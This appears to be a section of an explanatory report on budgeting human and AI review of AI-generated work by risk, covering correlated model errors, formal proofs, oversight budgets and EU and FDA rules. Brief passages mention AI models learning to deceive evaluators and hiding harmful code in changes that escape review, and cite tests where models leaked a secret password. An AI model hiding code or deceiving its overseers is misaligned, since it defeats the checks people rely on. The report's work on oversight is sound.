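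MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) takes a different lesson from engineering, which is that mature industries don't start an operation until they can show that it meets their risk standard. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and the article's author previously assessed risks at ExxonMobil. The article estimates that the highest risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in 1,000,000. The survey's lower figure is more than 16,000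 times Compton's limit.

The author also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Operators can usually correct an evident failure, but they discover a hidden one in an emergency. Training a model to pass tests for deception can turn an evident failure into a hidden one, because the model may learn to deceive without being caught. The author therefore wants AI companies to publish the *residual risk* they think remains after their precautions, and favours an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do so safely.

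This argument needs only the rule that whoever proposes a dangerous operation must first show that it is safe, so it does not depend on engineering methods working on AI. Its weak point is the 5% to 10% estimate, which comes from a survey of opinion, whereas a refinery's estimates draw on decades of equipment records. The author concedes that the argument compares the total risk from a whole field with the yearly risk from one source, and leaves out the benefits of AI. But even if the survey estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be well above Compton's limit.

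Achiam's approach is more practical for drawings, parts lists and most other work that someone can check before use. The office can specify the work, measure p and wait for a new audit before trusting a new model. Byrnes's objection becomes decisive when an AI system acts on its own in situations unlike any in the sample, and when nobody could undo a failure. Agents that do familiar work with occasional unfamiliar steps fall between these cases, and their average failure rate may be a poor guide to how often those steps fail.

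Redundancy makes an AI system more reliable only to the extent that the copies fail independently. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that if 99.9% of AI copies behaved well, developers could build a reliable system out of unreliable ones, as engineers often do. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra copies would have helped only with the mixed third. Another commenter, who had worked on large cloud systems, reported that beyond 99.9% reliability each further improvement costs far more than the last, whereas under the logarithmic rule each tenfold reduction in failures should cost the same. This experience is consistent with a system in which the easy faults have been fixed and the remaining ones get past every check.

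## Matching the review of AI-generated work to its risk

Suppose a software team uses an AI system to write code changes and sorts them into three tiers by what a fault would cost. In each tier, 5% of the changes are faulty, an invented figure well inside the range of measured AI failure rates. Automated tests cost $0.50 per change and catch 70% of faults. A human review costs $60 and catches 60% of the faults that reach it. The team correctly repairs every fault found, at no extra cost.

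| | Internal reports | Customer website | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cost, L | $50 | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss with no check | $2.50 | $250 | $100,000 |
| Loss avoided by the tests | $1.75 | $175 | $70,000 |
| Expected loss after the tests | $0.75 | $75 | $30,000 |
| Loss avoided by one review | $0.45 | $45 | $18,000 |

The tests are worth running in every tier. They leave 1.5% of changes faulty, so a $60 review pays only if a fault costs more than 60/(0.015 × 0.6), or about $6,700. Changes to the internal reports and the website should therefore go out without review. The website is a close call, since a review there would break even if the tests caught 60% of faults instead of 70%. The team should keep auditing a sample of the changes it doesn't review, because the next model may fail more often.

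For the payment system, the logarithmic rule calls for seven reviews if the reviewers miss faults independently. The seventh review would reduce the expected loss by $74, and an eighth by only $29. But reviewers often miss the same faults. Suppose that no reviewer can find a quarter of the faults that pass the tests, and that each reviewer independently finds 80% of the rest. One reviewer still catches 60% of the faults that pass the tests, and the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, about what researchers found for pairs of nurses and radiologists.

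| Review of a payment change | Loss avoided if independent | Loss avoided if overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| First | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Second | $7,200 | $3,600 |
| Third | $2,880 | $720 |
| Fourth | $1,152 | $144 |
| Fifth | $461 | $29 |
| Sixth | $184 | $6 |
| Seventh | $74 | $1 |

With overlapping reviewers, the team should stop at four. That leaves an expected loss of $7,536 per change, compared with $49 after seven independent reviews. Almost all of the $7,536 comes from faults that no reviewer can see, so more reviewers won't help. A different kind of check that found half of the remaining faults would be worth up to $3,768 per change.

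The team could also limit the damage by releasing each payment change to 1% of customers first and reversing it automatically if something goes wrong. If that capped the failure cost at $20,000, the expected loss after the tests would be $300. One review would cut it to $120, and a second would not be worth its cost. This works only for faults that show up quickly and can be undone. A change that leaks customers' card numbers may harm them before anyone notices.

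### Finding the changes that need a review

The tiers reflect only the cost of failure. Within the website tier, a review is worth its cost for any change that has more than a 2% chance of being faulty after the tests. If a tenth of the website changes touch an unfamiliar part of the program and contain half of the faults, 7.5% of those changes are still faulty after testing. Reviewing one of them avoids $225 of expected loss, so the team should review those changes and skip the rest. In the Swedish mammography trial, a second radiologist likewise read only the high-risk scans.

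In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, Cook recommends considering the cost of an error and the cost of validating the output before giving a task to AI. Both are low for image generation, because a bad picture usually does little harm and a glance is enough to judge it. The worst tasks are those where both are high. This is a useful way to start sorting tasks, but it leaves out p, the probability of failure, which determines whether the website changes need a review.

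A second AI model can estimate p by scoring each item, but someone then has to choose the threshold score at which an item can go out without human review. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, do this with the help of experts. A generator model proposes an answer and a verifier model scores it. The first answer to reach the threshold goes out. If the score is too low, the generator may try again, up to a set number of rounds. If no answer reaches the threshold, a human expert takes over.

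Before the system goes into use, experts grade a sample of the answers that it would release under various rules, each combining a threshold with a round limit. If B of the R answers graded under a rule are wrong, the rule passes only if B or fewer errors would be very unlikely when each answer has probability α of being wrong, where α is the highest tolerable error rate. For a single rule with a tolerance of 5%, 59 graded answers without an error would be enough at the usual 95% confidence. Testing many rules at once requires stronger evidence for each, since one could pass by luck. The organisation then picks the passing rule that releases the most answers.

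Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%. As experts graded more answers, the share of questions the AI handled alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the tolerance or released at most 1.3% of answers. Raising the threshold does not always lower the error rate, so it is hard to set by intuition.

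Experts still had to do three quarters of the work, and they would have to grade a new sample whenever either model changed. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across released answers, so the rate could be much higher for some kinds of question. The tolerance should depend on the cost of a mistake relative to the cost of the expert's time, as in the choice between using a drawing and redrawing it. A tolerance of 5% suits questions where a mistake costs about 20 times as much as the expert's time.

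Sometimes the aim is to measure how well AI does on many tasks, which calls for a different division of effort. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a firm that uses AI to predict survey answers and pays people for real answers to correct the predictions. Let w be a question's importance, c the cost of one human answer, and A its difficulty, meaning the variance in people's answers that the AI's prediction can't explain. With n human answers, the weighted error is roughly wA/n. For a fixed budget, the total error is smallest when an extra dollar reduces it equally on every question, so wA/(cn²) must be the same for all of them. The number of answers to buy is therefore proportional to

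√(wA/c)

In a real survey of 68 questions, the hardest was about ten times as difficult as the easiest. If the two were equally important and cost the same to answer, the hardest would get only about three times as many human answers as the easiest. Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them from the human answers as they arrive. It matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations, but at most 4.5% fewer in the real survey. The gains were larger in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, with errors up to 40% lower than under an equal split.

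The software team could use this rule to divide its audits among different kinds of change, but not to decide how many people should review one payment change. The rule contains a square root because the error of an average over n audits falls slowly, in proportion to 1/n. Each independent review of a single change removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, so the formula for the number of reviewers contains a logarithm instead.

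### When one model checks another

AI reviews are usually worth adding because they are so cheap. Not counting false alarms, a $1 AI review of a website change pays for itself if it catches just 1.3% of the faults that pass the tests. The danger is that people will treat several AI reviews as independent and skip other checks as a result.

One proposal is to let several copies of a model vote. In the system of Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, n checkers judge each answer, and the generator tries again until at least k of them approve. If a share b of answers are bad, and bad and good answers win the vote with probabilities P(bad) and P(good), the failure rate among accepted answers is

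b·P(bad) / (b·P(bad) + (1 − b)·P(good))

They tested it on two older OpenAI models. After a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer in 62% of trials. With six checkers the rate fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed a secret password in 22% of trials without checkers and 3.2% with them. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predictions match its own formula only if the threshold is three. Each test used a single problem or attack, so the percentages may not apply to others.

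Watts and Sokol calculate that more checkers could reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion at 41 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. This works only if checkers approve at least one good answer more often than any bad one. Watts and Sokol accept that this can't be guaranteed when there are very many possible answers. If 10% of answers are wrong and 1% of those get past every checker, at least 0.1% of accepted answers will be wrong, no matter how many checkers vote.

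Checking AI-generated work with a model from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

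In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using two methods to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the second method, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

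The formula for overlapping misses helps explain this. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces the share to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

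Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were false. The method can't detect an error that both models make consistently.

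Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula for repeated faults in an audit, the panel was worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)

or about 2.2 independent votes. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Some of those cases may have been reasonable readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

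Correlations between pairs of models can understate the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations. On coding problems, the shared failure rate was 7.9%. Voting can't correct these failures, because no model gave the right answer. The mathematics rate is based on only 17 problems that every model failed, and its confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

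### Checks that cost less than the work

Some checks avoid these shared errors because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of the answer. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is correct. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook calls such easily checked evidence a certificate. A simpler check looks for consistency, for example by confirming that the money entering a transaction equals the money leaving it. This takes almost no effort, but it misses errors that leave the transaction balanced.

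A *machine-checked proof* goes further. Its author writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this method suits AI especially well because it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense. The proof assistant rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

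Retrying until an answer passes is much riskier with an ordinary check than with a proof assistant. Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly in 1% of attempts, and a reviewer passes every correct attempt and catches 99% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the reviewer passes 100 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. A proof assistant almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the model can fail thousands of times without making the accepted proofs less reliable.

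AI has also made proofs much less work to write. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took experts about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but no one needs to read it all. Claude also found bugs in the libraries that had gone undetected for years.

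The proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which feeds data into part of a library. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of the programs' own internal checks for every input under 64 MB, while ordinary tests try only some inputs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). But the proofs don't show that a library gives the right output, since even a program that ignored its input and stopped at once would satisfy the same properties. They also assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system.

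A proof doesn't show that people proved the right thing or that their assumptions hold. Cook considers proving the wrong thing far more likely than a bug in the proof assistant. He also gives an example of assumptions that don't hold, from work on Amazon's delivery drones. Someone had formally verified collision-avoidance software, but the guarantee applied only if two objects flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude.

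For the payment system, a proof could be the different kind of check the team needs. If half of the faults reviewers can't see were memory errors, a proof that ruled those out would be worth about $3,750 per change. It would not stop the system from charging a customer twice unless someone included "one charge per order" in the properties to prove. If the same model writes the code and states those properties, it may misread the requirements in both, so people should at least review the properties.

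Mathematics has the same division between work that a machine can check and work that someone has to read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The verification status of the results varied, and OpenAI had warned that some of those without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

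Three withdrawals out of 722 would be a failure rate of 0.4%, but that is only a lower bound, because nobody could have read all the others in a day. If 400 of the manuscripts had no formal proof and a specialist needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all would take about four years of full-time work. For a result with a formal proof, a reader mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. The break-even rule suggests starting with the unformalised results that other mathematicians want to build on, since a mistake in a paper that nobody uses does little harm.

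### Low stakes, high stakes and the oversight budget

AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) sorts decisions in a similar way. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average performance over a long time counts. Developers can then check a sample of decisions afterwards and retrain the system if it does badly. Good average performance is not enough in a *high-stakes* situation, because a few bad decisions can do serious harm before anyone can correct the system.

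The internal reports are low-stakes and the payment system is high-stakes, but a low cost per fault doesn't always make a process low-stakes. The stakes depend on the total harm done before the problem is corrected, which grows with volume and delay as well as with the cost per fault, L. Suppose an AI system sends customers 10,000 messages a day, 5% of them are faulty, and each fault costs the firm $50. The firm loses $25,000 a day, or $175,000 if it takes a week to notice and correct the problem.

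The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that cost is a more central problem in overseeing AI than the one often discussed, actions too subtle for any person to understand. He makes this claim at least for early systems not much smarter than people. People could judge almost any single action by such a system if they had enough time, but it would take far too many actions for them to check each one so thoroughly. Developers therefore have to choose how much to spend on checking each action, and this *oversight budget* determines how subtle a fault they can find. Better oversight methods would let them find subtler faults for the same money.

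The review budget should be larger for riskier actions. If the software team makes 1,000 changes a week, 20 of them to the payment system, then spreading $4,800 evenly leaves $4.80 a change, which is too little to pay for a review. The same money would pay for four reviews of every payment change.

Reviewing some changes less than others creates a weakness if the AI system might hide harmful code, because it could put that code in a change that nobody reviews. The level of review should therefore depend on what a change could do, whatever its stated purpose. If the code for an internal report can reach the payment database, it needs the same review as payment code. Removing that access may take less work than reviewing the code for every report.

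Shlegeris also notes that oversight can fall short because reviewers get through too few actions or because their verdicts arrive too late. Late verdicts leave AI agents waiting for approval and make it harder to retrain a system while it works. Hiring more reviewers solves the first problem, but a careful review of one difficult change can still take a day. For urgent changes, the delay may cost more than the reviewer's time, so c should include the cost of the delay.

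### Is verification the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will limit the growth of the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification depends on scarce experts and on how long a mistake takes to come to light, which can be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a bad investment. This gives four kinds of task:

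| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In Catalini and colleagues' model, automation becomes cheaper faster than verification does, so more tasks enter the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms use the unverified output anyway because they keep the gains while others bear part of the losses. Making firms liable for failures makes them willing to spend more on verification. The supply of experts may also shrink, since AI takes over the junior work in which people learn to recognise mistakes. The researchers call having AI verify AI a "tempting shortcut" and warn that shared blind spots would create false confidence. The measurements of shared errors support that warning.

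Human review can become a bottleneck when AI writes the changes. If a change takes a person ten hours to write and one hour to review, it takes 11 hours of human time. If AI does all the writing but a person still reviews every change, each one takes one hour of human time, so the same staff can produce at most 11 times as many.

The strongest objection to the model is that much of this work doesn't need a person to verify it. After the tests, an unreviewed change to the internal reports has an expected loss of only 75 cents, so it is worth having if it saves someone a few minutes. In the model, however, unverified work by AI agents adds nothing to output and counts as waste and risk. If only one change in 20 needs a review, the limit on output rises from 11 to 220 times the original level.

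The argument is also partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as "execution" once it becomes measurable, as when a program passes an automated test. They reserve the word "verification" for checks that nobody has automated, so it can hardly stop being scarce. They accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. The severity of the bottleneck therefore depends on how many other checks people can turn into tests and proofs, and the 123 libraries suggest that this can happen quickly.

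Slow feedback makes human work hard to check too. It has always been hard to judge a company's strategy before the results come in. AI can make the problem worse by producing many more plausible strategies, but a firm can still choose to act on only one.

Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that companies have mostly used AI where they can check the output quickly, as with summaries, images and code. This early adoption fits the theory. The argument applies best to work like the payment system, where failures are expensive, reviewers share blind spots, and nobody can state every requirement precisely enough to prove that the work meets it.

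### European and American rules

Some regulators already require more oversight where the risk is higher. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it.

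Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028.

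The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out a more explicit scale in its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance covers AI models that provide evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the model's risk by combining *model influence* (how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how much harm a wrong decision could do). The higher the risk, the more evidence the company should provide that the model is credible in that role.

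In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which patients in a trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, and the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing the batch. A wrong volume could still harm a patient, but the decision relies less on the model, so the risk is lower.

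In this report's terms, decision consequence corresponds to L, and model influence is roughly the chance that no other evidence would expose the model's mistake. The rating leaves out p, which is reasonable because the company gathers the evidence to find out how often the model fails. As in aviation, the stakes determine how strong that evidence must be. A company can lower the rating by adding a separate check.

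The European rule puts more weight on people who can step in while the system is running, and it gives no scale for how much oversight is enough. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its field of use, so two recruitment systems with very different error rates can face the same requirement. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the system's mistakes the overseers catch, although a company could do so by planting known errors in the overseers' ordinary work.
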